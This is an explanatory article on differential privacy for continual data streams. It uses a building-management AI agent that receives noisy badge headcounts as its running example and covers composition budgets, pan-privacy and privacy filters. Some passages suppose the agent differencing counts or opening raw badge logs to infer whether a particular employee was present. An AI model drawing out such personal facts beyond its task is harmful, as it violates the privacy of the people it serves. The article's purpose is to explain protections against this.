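# Differential privacy under continual observation for long-running AI agents

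## Private data streams and the agent that watches them

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people. A procedure meets the standard when adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result, so nobody who reads the result can tell with confidence whether the record was there. Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise of a known size. Researchers first developed differential privacy for fixed databases. Continual observation is a harder setting in which data keep arriving for months or years, the procedure publishes a new result after each arrival, and readers may keep all the results.

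Suppose an AI agent runs an office tower where about a thousand people work on an ordinary weekday. It manages the heating, the lifts, the cleaning rotas and the number of guards at night. To do this, it needs to know how full the building is but not who is inside, and it never gets the badge records. Every fifteen minutes, the access-control system counts the badges in the building, adds noise to the total and sends the result to the agent. The owners intend this to continue for years.

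Exact totals would not protect privacy, even though a total names nobody. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a differencing attack on a medical database, in which someone asks how many people have a certain trait, asks again with Mr X left out, and subtracts to learn whether he has it. In the tower, the agent can subtract each count from the next one. If the exact count goes from 11 to 12 early on a Sunday, and a calendar shows that one employee had planned to come in, the agent can infer that she came.

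An agent is well placed to make this sort of inference. It can store every reading, compare the readings with calendars and delivery slips, and look for patterns that no human facility manager would have the patience to find. It may also run for a long time without anyone checking on it. In 2026, Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* reported one marketing executive's account of coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours at a stretch. So it matters how much a persistent and possibly very capable agent can learn about one person from a long series of noisy counts.

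### The guarantee in symbols and in odds

In this example, the access-control system is the mechanism, the trusted procedure that reads the raw data and publishes noisy outputs. The agent is the observer. Badge data enter the mechanism in one batch every quarter hour and form the stream x = (x₁, …, x_T). The horizon T is the number of time steps at which the mechanism publishes an output. At four outputs an hour, T = 35,040 for one year. The transcript is the whole sequence of messages between the mechanism and the observer.

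Two streams are neighbours if they differ only in what the guarantee has to hide. Here let that be one badge at one reading: in x the badge of an employee, Anna, is inside at 10.15, and in x′ it is not. (Hiding everything Anna does over the years is a stronger demand.) A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

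The probabilities come from the mechanism's random choices, so the definition requires no assumptions about how people behave. The inequality holds in both directions because x and x′ are interchangeable. The guarantee is called "pure" when δ = 0 and "approximate" when δ > 0.

Bayes' rule turns the pure version into a statement about belief. Suppose the observer knows every badge in the building except Anna's, and has some prior odds that hers is inside. After an output o, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by Pr[M(x) = o] / Pr[M(x′) = o]. Pure privacy keeps that ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, and therefore

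Pr[x | o] / Pr[x′ | o] ≤ e^ε · Pr[x] / Pr[x′].

In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted shows how quickly the privacy guarantee weakens as ε grows. At ε = 1.1, a 50% suspicion can rise to about 75%. At ε = 5, a 10% suspicion can rise to 94%. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) had smaller values in mind, typically 0.01 or 0.1 and sometimes ln 2 or ln 3, and regarded the choice of ε as a social question.

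An observer learns something about people in general from any useful statistic, and that knowledge can shift their beliefs about Anna too. Assuming that the observer already knows everyone else's data separates this effect from what Anna's own record reveals. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) lists this all-but-one observer among three devices in the literature for making that separation.

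δ needs more care than its usual gloss, "the probability that something goes wrong". Consider a mechanism that picks one of a thousand badge records at random and publishes it in full. Changing one record affects the output only when the draw lands on it, so the mechanism satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1000. Yet it exposes somebody every time it runs. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, use a mechanism of this kind as a warning against purely additive definitions, and conclude that approximate privacy means something when δ is below about ε²/n, with n the number of records. For a thousand records and ε = 0.1 that comes to one in 100,000.

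A nonzero δ is worth accepting because it permits noise from the normal distribution, with which a few rare outputs can change the odds by any factor. *The privacy loss random variable* works through the example of a count with normal noise of variance 3. The odds change by a factor of more than 3 in about 5.4% of runs. Most of those runs exceed 3 only slightly, so weighting each by how far it exceeds 3 gives a smaller δ, about 0.011.

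### How the noise does its work

The amount of noise a statistic needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one protected contribution can change it. The sensitivity Δf is the maximum of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all neighbouring x and x′, with the absolute differences summed if f returns several numbers. Adding or removing one badge changes a headcount by 1, so its sensitivity is 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δf/ε. The distribution's density, exp(−|z|/b)/(2b), peaks sharply at zero and decays exponentially on both sides. Ted's example also applies to the tower, with ε = ln 3 and an observer who is unsure whether the building holds 1,000 people or 1,001 including Anna.

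- A reading of 999 is exactly three times as likely if the true count is 1,000, so the odds move threefold against Anna's being there.
- A reading of 1,000.5 is equally likely either way and the odds stay put.
- A reading of 1,003 is three times as likely if the count is 1,001. If Anna is in fact at home, the observer has just moved in the wrong direction.

An extreme reading of 900 would carry no more information about Anna than 999 did. Both readings lie below the two candidate counts, where the ratio between the two density curves is always 3. This constant ratio is why Laplace noise gives pure differential privacy and normal noise does not.

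The average error is 1/ε, however many people are in the building. At ε = 0.1, readings are off by 10 people on average, and one in twenty is off by more than 30. That is accurate enough for an agent ventilating a tower of a thousand people, but nearly worthless on a floor with six.

| ε | Most that one output can multiply the odds by | An even guess can rise to | Average error of a headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
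| 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.2% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 10 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 3 | 75% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.2 |

Published headcounts need more noise when one badge can affect several of them. With m overlapping headcounts (such as everyone, everyone in finance, and everyone under thirty), the sensitivity can reach m, and each count then needs noise of scale m/ε. Headcounts by floor don't need the extra noise, because a badge is on only one floor at a time. Dwork and Roth prove a bound that implies a tower with forty floors could publish all forty counts at ε = 1 with a 95% chance that none is off by more than about 6.7.

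All of this assumes that someone trustworthy holds the raw records. Randomised response, which social scientists used in surveys on illegal behaviour long before differential privacy was defined, removes that assumption. The respondent flips a coin in secret. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully; if it lands tails, she flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. She therefore says yes with probability 3/4 if that is the true answer and 1/4 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* gives the general rule, which is to tell the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise give the opposite answer.

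At ε = 0.1 that probability is 0.525, barely better than a coin toss. The table's third column has the same figure because an observer who starts at even odds and hears one answer should believe it with a probability equal to the chance that it is true.

Because the error rate is public, an analyst can correct for it in the aggregate. Under the coin-flip version, 400 yeses among 1,000 answers suggest a true share of about 30%. But respondents who don't want to trust the access-control system must each add their own noise, which makes the total much less accurate. With a thousand respondents at ε = 0.1, the corrected headcount has a standard deviation of roughly 316 people, compared with 14 when a single Laplace draw is added to the total.

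### What a cleverer observer can and cannot gain

Post-processing is any computation on published outputs that does not use the raw data again, and it cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. To prove this, let f be the function the observer computes from the output, S any set of conclusions, and T_S the set of outputs that f maps into S. Then Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ S] equals Pr[M(x) ∈ T_S], which by the definition is at most e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T_S] + δ, and that equals e^ε · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ S] + δ. If f is randomized, it is a mixture of fixed functions, and averaging over them preserves the inequality.

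The argument holds for any f, from a spreadsheet formula to the entire reasoning of a system far more capable than any that exists. It also holds however much computing power the observer has, whereas most encryption is safe only because an attacker can't finish a calculation. The prior odds already include whatever the observer knows from other sources. The guarantee could hardly work by shutting the observer out. Dwork and Roth point out that encryption separates the intended reader from the eavesdropper, but in data analysis they are the same party. Here, the agent that has to learn the headcount is also the one that might try to learn about Anna.

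A weak observer may extract much less than the e^ε bound allows, so a large ε can look harmless for years. At ε = 5, much of the apparent safety comes from the observer's limitations and shrinks when the owners install a better model, whereas at ε = 0.1 even a better model can learn little.

The limit on what an observer can learn rises when several records change together. If a mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy at ε for one record, it does so at kε for any k records, a property Dwork and Roth call group privacy. Suppose Anna and nine colleagues always arrive on the same shuttle bus, and the observer knows it. Whether Anna is in or out now changes ten badge records instead of one. At ε = 0.1, the observer's odds that she is in can change by a factor of e, about 2.7, which can raise a 50% guess to 73%. Under approximate differential privacy, δ also grows to k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ, nearly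 25 times its original size in this case.

Ted writes that the odds bounds still hold for an attacker with only partial knowledge. That is true if other people's records carry no information about the target's, but in the shuttle bus example they do. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's formulation avoids this problem by comparing what the observer concludes about Anna when the mechanism uses her record with what it concludes when the mechanism doesn't. The two conclusions are nearly the same, whatever the observer believed beforehand. Her nine colleagues' badges may still reveal information about her, but they would do so even if she had left her own badge at home.

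### One guarantee for the whole transcript

Until 2010, research on differential privacy dealt almost entirely with static data. Dwork and colleagues wanted to use it for monitoring changing data, such as traffic, search trends or influenza. Their running example was a website where people checked their own symptoms for H1N1 flu. Health officials would want to follow the site's totals as the outbreak moved. A mechanism for such a site has to publish repeatedly, and the privacy condition has to cover everything it publishes.

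*Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman, 2026) gives the current form of the definition. The inequality is the one above, but M(x) now stands for the entire output sequence (a₁, …, a_T), and S for any set of such sequences. A single ε covers all 35,040 of the year's readings. If a mechanism meets this condition, the agent's perfect memory does not weaken the guarantee, because storing the readings, averaging them and returning to them three years later are all post-processing.

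The total privacy loss from a promise of ε = 0.1 per reading depends on how many readings one contribution can affect. Anna's 10.15 entry affects only the 10.15 headcount. But if the system also publishes a running total of everyone who has entered since January, her entry raises every later total, and the privacy losses add up under the rules of composition. Bun and colleagues identify this effect on all later outputs as the source of the difficulty in the streaming setting.

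### Receiving private outputs, or holding private data

So far the agent has received only the private output of the mechanism, and the post-processing guarantee depends on that. An agent can also hold the private data while other people observe its replies. Suppose the tenants let the building agent read their calendars and the badge log, and visitors ask it which afternoons the finance department is quiet. The visitors are now the observers, and the agent's answers are the outputs. Post-processing doesn't protect the tenants here, because each answer uses the raw data again.

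Many commercial assistants are in this second position. In *Chatbots to always-on AI*, the journalist Shivam describes OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, as agents that retain context across projects and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. Telling such an agent to be discreet does not guarantee any particular ε, and neither does the randomness in a language model's wording, unless somebody has proved that it keeps the output probabilities for neighbouring inputs within the required ratio. To guarantee differential privacy, a designer has to place a mechanism between the private data and the reply.

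The same agent can occupy both positions at once, in which case people have only the privacy protection of the weaker one. If the tower's agent receives noised headcounts through one channel but can open the badge log through another, the noise doesn't protect anyone from the agent.

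## What is hidden: one event or one person

The claim "this stream is differentially private with ε = 0.1" is incomplete without a definition of neighbouring streams, because differential privacy compares the outputs for neighbouring streams. Suppose the tower's access-control system published its entire badge log, with names and times, and left out only the colour of each lanyard. If neighbouring streams differ only in the colour of one lanyard, the output is the same for both, so the system satisfies the definition with ε = 0. No one would accept that choice of neighbours, but what ε measures always depends on the choice.

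### The flu site and the search engine

Dwork and colleagues distinguished two kinds of neighbour, which give event-level and user-level privacy. Event-level privacy hides any single interaction. On their example of an H1N1 self-assessment site, this hides everything a visitor did there, because they assumed that each visitor fills in the form once. But one person may use a search engine thousands of times, and hiding any one search does little for the rest of her history. User-level privacy requires the outputs to have nearly the same distribution whether or not her data are in the stream, no matter how often she visits or how her visits interleave with other people's.

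Let X be the set of symbols that can occur in a stream. Two streams S and S′ of equal length are user-level neighbours if, for some x and x′ in X, replacing some occurrences of x in S with x′ produces S′. They are event-level neighbours if the replacement changes at most one position. One symbol can stand for "nothing happened", so that removing a visit leaves an empty time step and doesn't shift later events.

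This formula protects a whole person only if each person has a single symbol. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010), which introduced user-level privacy, took X to be the set of IP addresses and ignored the text of the queries. If the tower's symbols combined a badge with a door, such as "Anna, east entrance" and "Anna, garage", replacing one symbol would hide only Anna's use of one door. A user-level claim about that log has to cover changing every symbol with Anna's badge number at once.

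### Five hundred entries

Suppose the system publishes a running total of entries and protects each entry at ε = 0.1. Anna works 250 days a year and goes out for lunch each day, so she badges in 500 times. Group privacy applies to her entries just as it did to the ten badges on the shuttle bus. *Differentially Private Continual Monitoring of Heavy Hitters from Distributed Streams* gives a user-level bound of mε for streams, where m is the largest number of items any user contributes. For Anna's 500 entries that is ε = 50, so together they can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

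That bound is too weak to be useful in practice. An observer who initially saw a one-in-a-billion chance that Anna works in the tower could end up with odds of five trillion to one that she does, without violating the guarantee. A particular mechanism may leak far less than the bound allows, but showing that would require a separate analysis. With approximate privacy, the conversion fails altogether. Group privacy multiplies δ by about 2 × 10²⁴ here, so a δ of one in 100,000 per entry rises far above 1, and any procedure satisfies a guarantee with a δ that large.

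The same ε = 0.1 can therefore mean very different privacy guarantees. The table is based on the assumption that Anna spends eight hours a day in the building, so her badge is counted in 32 quarter-hour headcounts a day.

| What ε = 0.1 covers | How many in Anna's year | Bound on ε for the year | Most that the odds can change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she does that year | 1 | 0.1 | a factor of 1.1 |
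| One day | 250 | 25 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| One entry | 500 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Her badge at one reading | 8,000 | 800 | about 10³⁴⁷ |

To give Anna ε = 0.1 for the whole year under this rule, the system would have to protect each entry at ε = 0.0002. Laplace noise for a single count at that level has an average error of 5,000, in a building of a thousand people, though mechanisms designed for user-level privacy can do better. The rule also requires a known maximum number of entries, m, and a stream that runs for years has no maximum unless somebody imposes one. After ten years at ε = 0.1 per entry, Anna has 5,000 entries and a bound of ε = 500.

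Event-level privacy also protects people less the more often they visit. A courier who comes once gets the full protection of ε = 0.1, while people who use the building every day get the weakest protection. That may suit a clinic whose patients mostly come once, but it is a poor fit for an office.

### Units between the event and the person

Several definitions lie between these two. One, w-event privacy, covers whatever happens within any w consecutive time steps. Under attribute-level privacy, neighbouring streams differ only in one field of a person's data, such as the floor where Anna works. This can hide her floor without hiding her presence, but it doesn't help if her job title, which is the same in both streams, reveals her floor.

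In *Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model with Differential Privacy*, Jain, Kalemaj and colleagues (2023) study item-level privacy, where neighbouring streams differ in any number of entries about one item. If each item is one person's badge, this amounts to user-level privacy. If the items are products in a shop, it hides whether anyone bought a particular product, but it doesn't give the same protection to the whole history of a customer who bought forty products, because that history is spread over forty items.

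Jain and colleagues study a mechanism that continually publishes how many different items are present as items come and go. If it published only a final count, one event or one whole item could change that count by at most 1, so an error of about 1/ε would be enough under either event-level or item-level privacy. For continual publication with a fixed ε and a small δ, they prove that the worst-case error must grow with the stream length T, at least as fast as T^(1/4) under event-level privacy and, up to logarithmic factors, T^(1/3) under item-level privacy.

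One event can matter this much because the count depends on history. Suppose the system regards Anna as present when it has logged more entries than exits for her, and the reader misses her first entry. Her balance then moves between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, so the headcount leaves her out on every visit. If the system accepts entries only from people who are out and exits only from people who are in, event-level privacy is possible with an error that grows as a power of log T. The item-level bound remains because all of one person's entries and exits together can still change the count many times.

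The number of such changes largely determines the error. Jain and colleagues call the largest number for any item the stream's maximum flippancy, w, and achieve item-level privacy with an error of about √w times logarithmic factors, up to a limit of roughly T^(1/3). Anna's 500 entries and 500 exits give her a flippancy of about 1,000 a year, whereas someone who joins a mailing list once and stays has a flippancy of 1. *Differentially Private Space-Efficient Algorithms for Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model* (2025), which aims to save memory, still uses the event-level unit for this problem, so neighbouring streams differ in at most one time step.

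### An arrival that moves everyone behind it

In all these definitions, removing Anna doesn't change the time step at which anyone else appears. That is realistic for a quarter-hour batch that can hold any number of badges, but not for a security gate that handles one person per time step. If Anna joins a queue at 8.55, everyone behind her passes the gate one step later than they would have without her.

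*Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) defines two streams as neighbours if one can be made from the other by inserting an event and delaying the entries after it by one step, up to the first empty step, which absorbs the delay. If there is no empty step, the last entry drops off the end of the stream.

The standard definition hides what Anna's entry contained. It also hides whether she took part, if her time step would otherwise have been empty. It doesn't cover the case where her presence shifts other people to different time steps, which can change almost every entry in the stream. Suppose the gate records a 1 for a visitor and a 0 for an employee, and the two alternate. Shifting the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 by one step changes every entry.

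For a running count, the error needed to hide the shift depends on how the mechanism adds noise. Andersson and colleagues show that if the noise is independent of the data, as it is in most of the best standard counters, the error must be at least about T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3), or √(T/ε) when δ = 0. Their mechanism, SimECC, gathers arrivals into buckets of random size and updates the count once per bucket. When Anna joins the queue, a bucket with one extra place can absorb the shift, so the buckets after it hold the same people as before. At most three bucket totals then differ, each by no more than 1, and an ordinary private counter can hide these differences. The mechanism also adds noise to the update times, since exact times would reveal the bucket sizes. Its error grows as a power of log T, as under the standard definition, but with larger constants.

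They tested the difference on synthetic streams of 10,000 steps, in which the probability of a 1 alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 every ten steps. An attacker who knew this schedule tried to tell from the published counts whether someone had inserted an extra 1 at the start. Holding the attacker's success rate to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, required about nine times SimECC's error with one standard counter and about three times with another. The regular schedule makes the attack easier because the extra 1 shifts the whole pattern, but office arrivals also follow schedules.

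This generalisation can go only so far while keeping the error small. Andersson and colleagues also considered neighbours whose running totals may separate and meet again any number of times, provided that one always trails the other by at most 1. They prove that every private counter for those neighbours has an error that grows at least as fast as about T^(1/3).

### Protecting the mechanism's own memory

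So far the observer has seen only published outputs, but the mechanism also has to store some data between time steps. If it stored Anna's badge number, anyone who obtained its memory through a break-in or a subpoena would see it. In their paper on pan-private algorithms, Dwork and colleagues recall a statistical study of drug use in Major League Baseball. Criminal investigators later used the study's urine samples, and 104 players who had tested positive lost their privacy.

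Pan-privacy extends the guarantee to the mechanism's internal state. For neighbouring streams, the mechanism's entire output and its memory at the moment of an intrusion must have nearly the same joint distribution. The definition covers only intrusions between time steps, because anyone watching while a record arrives could read it.

Their method for estimating what share of all possible users has appeared shows that this is feasible. In the tower, the mechanism keeps one bit for each badge in a random sample and sets each bit at first by a fair coin toss. Whenever a badge appears, the mechanism redraws that badge's bit, which becomes 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/4 (0.525 at ε = 0.1). Anna's bit has the same distribution after 500 entries as after one, so an intruder can't learn how often she came and learns very little about whether she came at all. Across many badges, the surplus of 1s still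 reveals roughly how many have appeared. The total privacy loss from an intrusion and a noisy final output is 2ε for Anna's whole history.

A second intrusion breaks the protection. If Anna's bit has changed since the first look, she must have badged in, because nothing else redraws it. *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (Amin, Joseph and Mao, 2019) shows that single-intrusion pan-privacy protects contributions made before the first intrusion or after the last one. To protect contributions made in between, the mechanism would have to randomise its memory at every step, since an intruder could look at any time. The paper proves that pure pan-privacy against multiple intrusions is equivalent to a form of local privacy, in which each contribution is already noisy when it reaches the mechanism. That brings back the large errors of randomised response.

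Dwork and colleagues prove that a pan-private counter that tolerates n intrusions must have an error of order √n. Their argument compares two inputs of n steps, with an intruder inspecting the counter's internal state after every step. One input is all zeros, and the other has a 1 at each step with probability 1/(c√n), for some constant c, so it typically contains about √n/c ones. Pan-privacy at every step keeps the two sequences of internal states so similar that the counter can't reliably distinguish the inputs. Its error must therefore be of order √n on at least one input, with probability close to one half or higher. For a year of quarter-hour readings, √n is about 187, before applying the bound's constant factor. The bound matters if the building agent has maintenance access to the counter's server, because it could then inspect the memory after every update.

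Encryption avoids the bound but gives a weaker kind of guarantee. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) considers a shared library computer, where a later user might inspect the memory for traces of an earlier one. The task is to count the devices on which some event has occurred at least once. If privacy must hold against an intruder with unlimited computing power, the error is √T times larger than under local privacy alone. The extra error disappears if the device keeps its state encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere, but privacy then holds only if the intruder can't break the encryption and the key holder refuses to help the intruder.

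### Visits, households, hours and absences

The definitions can protect less than people expect when what they consider one event produces many records. Anna would probably call a day at the office one visit, but the headcount stream includes her badge 32 times. If the system protects each reading at ε = 0.1, the bound for that visit is 3.2, and a 50% guess that she was in can rise to 96%. Lift and canteen records would raise the bound further. To protect visits, the owners have to define neighbours that differ in all the records of one visit, and cap the number of records a visit can produce.

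When a household shares an account, the guarantee covers each member at the same ε as the whole household, because user-level neighbours may differ in any subset of the account's entries. It does not protect members from one another if they can all open the account's history. A person with several accounts gets weaker protection. If Anna loses her badge and the system treats the replacement as a new user, her bound doubles.

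Moving an event to another time counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. Event-level privacy at ε therefore limits what the outputs reveal about whether Anna came at 10.15 or at 16.00 to 2ε, provided that no other data in either time step has to move. This limit holds only if the publication times reveal nothing about the events. A system that publishes a noisy total whenever someone badges in reveals the time of every entry, however much noise it adds to the total. The tower avoids this by publishing on a fixed quarter-hour schedule.

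Absence can be sensitive too, for example if Anna has been on sick leave all year and hasn't told her colleagues. Event-level privacy hides the difference between no visits and one, but a year of absence differs from her normal year by 500 entries. User-level privacy can hide all 500 if its neighbours include the stream in which each of her entries becomes "nothing happened". *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (Digalakis, 2023) distinguishes definitions that add or remove a record from those that change a record's value, and reports that the literature treats the choice as a matter of convenience. Here the choice affects whether absence is protected. A guarantee for additions and removals also covers changes, at 2ε, because a change amounts to removing one record and adding another. A guarantee for changes doesn't cover additions and removals when no value stands for absence. Neighbours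 then have the same number of records, so the mechanism could publish that number exactly, even if it revealed that Anna never came.

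## How repeated queries use up a privacy budget

Even when the owners have chosen the right neighbours, the guarantee weakens with every answer that draws on the same person's data. Suppose the tower keeps a register of the thousand people who work there, including who cycles to work and who needs help on the stairs in a fire. The agent never sees the register, but once a day it may ask how many people fit some description. The mechanism adds fresh Laplace noise to each count at ε = 0.1. Anna's record can change each count by 1, so each answer may reveal a little more about her. The privacy budget is the total ε (and δ) that all the answers together may use, and composition theorems are the rules for calculating how much they have used.

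### Three rules for adding up

Basic composition covers queries that satisfy pure differential privacy with parameters ε₁, …, ε_k. All the answers together satisfy it with

ε_total = ε₁ + … + ε_k.

Each answer has its own independent noise, so the probability of a series of k answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio of the series' probabilities under two neighbouring registers is therefore a product of k ratios, each at most e^ε for its query. Multiplying these bounds adds the εs, and any δs also add up.

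*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that pure privacy allows no better general rule than adding up the ε of every query. Its example uses k counts that are all higher by 1 in one register than in its neighbour. If every noisy answer lands above both candidate values, each answer shifts the odds by the full factor of e^ε in the same direction. This requires all k noise draws to be positive, which has a probability of 2^−k, or about one in 10¹¹⁰ for a year of daily questions. The pure privacy guarantee must hold even in that case, but with δ = 10⁻⁶ the approximate privacy guarantee can fail there.

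The privacy loss of an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two registers. Losses from independent answers add. Under pure privacy, each loss lies between −ε and ε, and it is negative when the noise produces an answer that is more probable under the wrong register. Steinke bounds the average loss of one answer by ε²/2 and its variance by ε². The average cannot reach ε because every possible answer would have to be e^ε times as probable under one register as under the other, and both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

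After k answers, the total loss therefore has an average of at most kε²/2 and a standard deviation of at most ε√k. For the tower's year these come to 1.8 and 1.9, while basic composition has to allow for 36.5. Advanced composition makes use of this difference. In the version that Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, quote for k queries with the same ε,

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

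The first term covers the average and the second the spread. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the second term comes to 5.26 standard deviations.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced, builds the same idea into the definition. It has one parameter, ρ, and requires the privacy loss Z to satisfy

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0.

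Roughly, large losses must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. A query that is private at ε satisfies the condition with ρ = ε²/2. Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to a statistic with sensitivity Δ satisfies it with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). The ρs of successive queries add up, and the total converts back to approximate privacy by

ε_total = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

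For k queries at the same ε, this is kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)). The table applies all three rules to the daily questions. The last two rules use a single δ of 10⁻⁶ for the whole period.

| Period | Basic | Advanced | zCDP | Part of the zCDP total due to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.005 |
| 30 days | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 365 days | 36.5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
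| 10 years | 365 | 70 | 50 | 18 |

For the first month, basic composition gives the lowest bound, because the other two rules start with a large allowance for unusually high losses. After that, the totals under those two rules grow roughly as √k, since positive and negative losses partly cancel. The average loss doesn't cancel, so it grows in proportion to k and eventually makes up most of the total. Under zCDP this happens after about 30 years, when the total has passed 110, and growth is close to linear from then on.

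The gap between 13.9 and 11.9 comes entirely from a looser bound on the average loss in the older theorem. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, quote a sharper form of advanced composition that also gives 11.9. zCDP works better when the noise is normal, because it then describes the loss exactly. It is also easier to use when queries have different parameters. Bun and Steinke point out that computing the best possible total for a mixture of (ε, δ) queries is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

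The same arithmetic applies to the quarter-hour headcounts if each has independent noise. For Anna's 8,000 readings in a year, zCDP lowers the earlier bound from ε = 800 to about 87, which still allows the odds to change by a 38-digit factor.

### What one year can afford

A total ε of 11.9 is a weak guarantee. It allows the odds to change by a factor of about 140,000, which is enough to turn a suspicion of one in a thousand into near certainty. The owners would do better to set the total first and then calculate the daily budget from it. If they want ε = 1 for the year, basic composition allows 1/365, or about 0.0027, per day, which results in an average error of 365 people in each answer.

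With δ = 10⁻⁶, Steinke's inverse of the zCDP conversion gives a total ρ of

(√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)))² ≈ 0.0175.

Spread over 365 days, that allows ε = 0.0098 a day, which gives an average error of 102 people. Using normal noise instead of Laplace noise lowers the average error to about 82. With errors this large, the agent could tell whether most people cycle to work, but not whether five or fifty need help on the stairs. If it asked once a week, the average error would be about 31.

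### Deciding as the answers come in

The rules above let the agent choose each question based on earlier answers, but they require the number of questions and the ε of each one to be fixed before the first answer. An agent may want to stop early once it has what it needs, or to use a larger ε for a second question when the first answer looks odd. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps running queries until an answer exceeds a threshold. Nobody can state a useful ε for this program in advance, because it might run for any length of time.

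Rogers and colleagues prove that waiting until the agent stops and then putting the ε values it used into the advanced formula can give an invalid bound. The total loss moves up and down like a random walk. On any one day fixed in advance, it exceeds the formula's bound with a probability of at most δ. But an observer that can choose when to stop can wait for a day when the loss exceeds the bound, and the chance that such a day comes at some point can be larger than δ.

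Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this situation. A privacy filter has a preset budget and checks each query before the mechanism answers it. If the query would take the total past the budget, the filter halts the interaction. Simply adding up the chosen εs gives a valid filter for pure privacy. For approximate privacy, their filter grew at the same rate as advanced composition but with larger constants. Whitehouse and colleagues removed that penalty. Their filter lets the agent continue as long as

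√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ² ≤ ε_total,

with the next query included in the sums. With 365 queries at ε = 0.1 the left side is again 11.9, so the freedom to choose the εs along the way costs nothing here.

Because each ε is squared, a query with a tenth of the noise adds a hundred times as much to Σεᵢ². At a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this filter would allow 365 queries at ε = 0.0098 each but only three at ε = 0.1, while the filter based on basic composition would allow ten at ε = 0.1. Basic composition is therefore better for an agent that needs a few accurate answers.

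The second tool, a privacy odometer, has no preset limit. It reports a running upper bound on the loss, and with probability 1 − δ all its readings are correct at once, so the bound holds whenever an observer chooses to stop. Rogers and colleagues prove that an odometer can't always match advanced composition. The unavoidable extra factor is at most about √(log log n) for n records, and it disappears when δ is far below 1/n. Whitehouse and colleagues construct several odometers, each tightest over a different range. One of them, tuned to the daily questions, gives a bound of 12.7 after a year and 53 after ten, compared with 11.9 and 50 for a total fixed in advance. An odometer only measures the loss, and *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) notes that, unlike a filter, it doesn't guarantee a bound set beforehand.

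### Sharper filters and their limits

These filters reduce each query to one or two numbers, which wastes some of the budget. Exact accounting instead tracks the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss, and numerical methods can now combine such distributions efficiently. The obvious filter based on exact accounting combines the distributions and stops before the result exceeds the budget. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this filter doesn't always provide the promised guarantee, even if every query satisfies pure differential privacy.

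The filter can let an agent exceed its budget when two possible next queries can't be ranked by how much they reveal, for example because one reveals more in typical runs and the other in rare ones. The agent can look at its earlier answers and pick whichever query would then do more damage to privacy. Each fixed sequence of queries may stay within the budget even though choosing between them this way exceeds it. Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the filter is safe for every budget only if any two combinations of permitted queries can be ranked. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) contains a similar result, though Regehr and colleagues found a gap in its proof that a stronger assumption would close. For an (ε, δ) budget, the real parameters exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only as a power of logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds.

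A filter could also save budget by counting only the privacy loss that actually occurred, allowing more queries when the noise misled the agent. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows that a filter with access to the real answers can sometimes permit arbitrarily more queries, but that natural-looking versions break the privacy guarantee. Suppose a query has a one-in-a-million chance of publishing Anna's record and otherwise returns a blank. The realised loss is zero until the record is published. A filter that uses only this loss and the queries still to come has the same inputs each time, so it never stops the queries, even though the chance of exposure keeps rising. The paper proves that no deterministic filter with only that information can protect every process and still be minimally useful. A filter that makes some of its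 decisions at random can do much better.

### Separate balances for separate people

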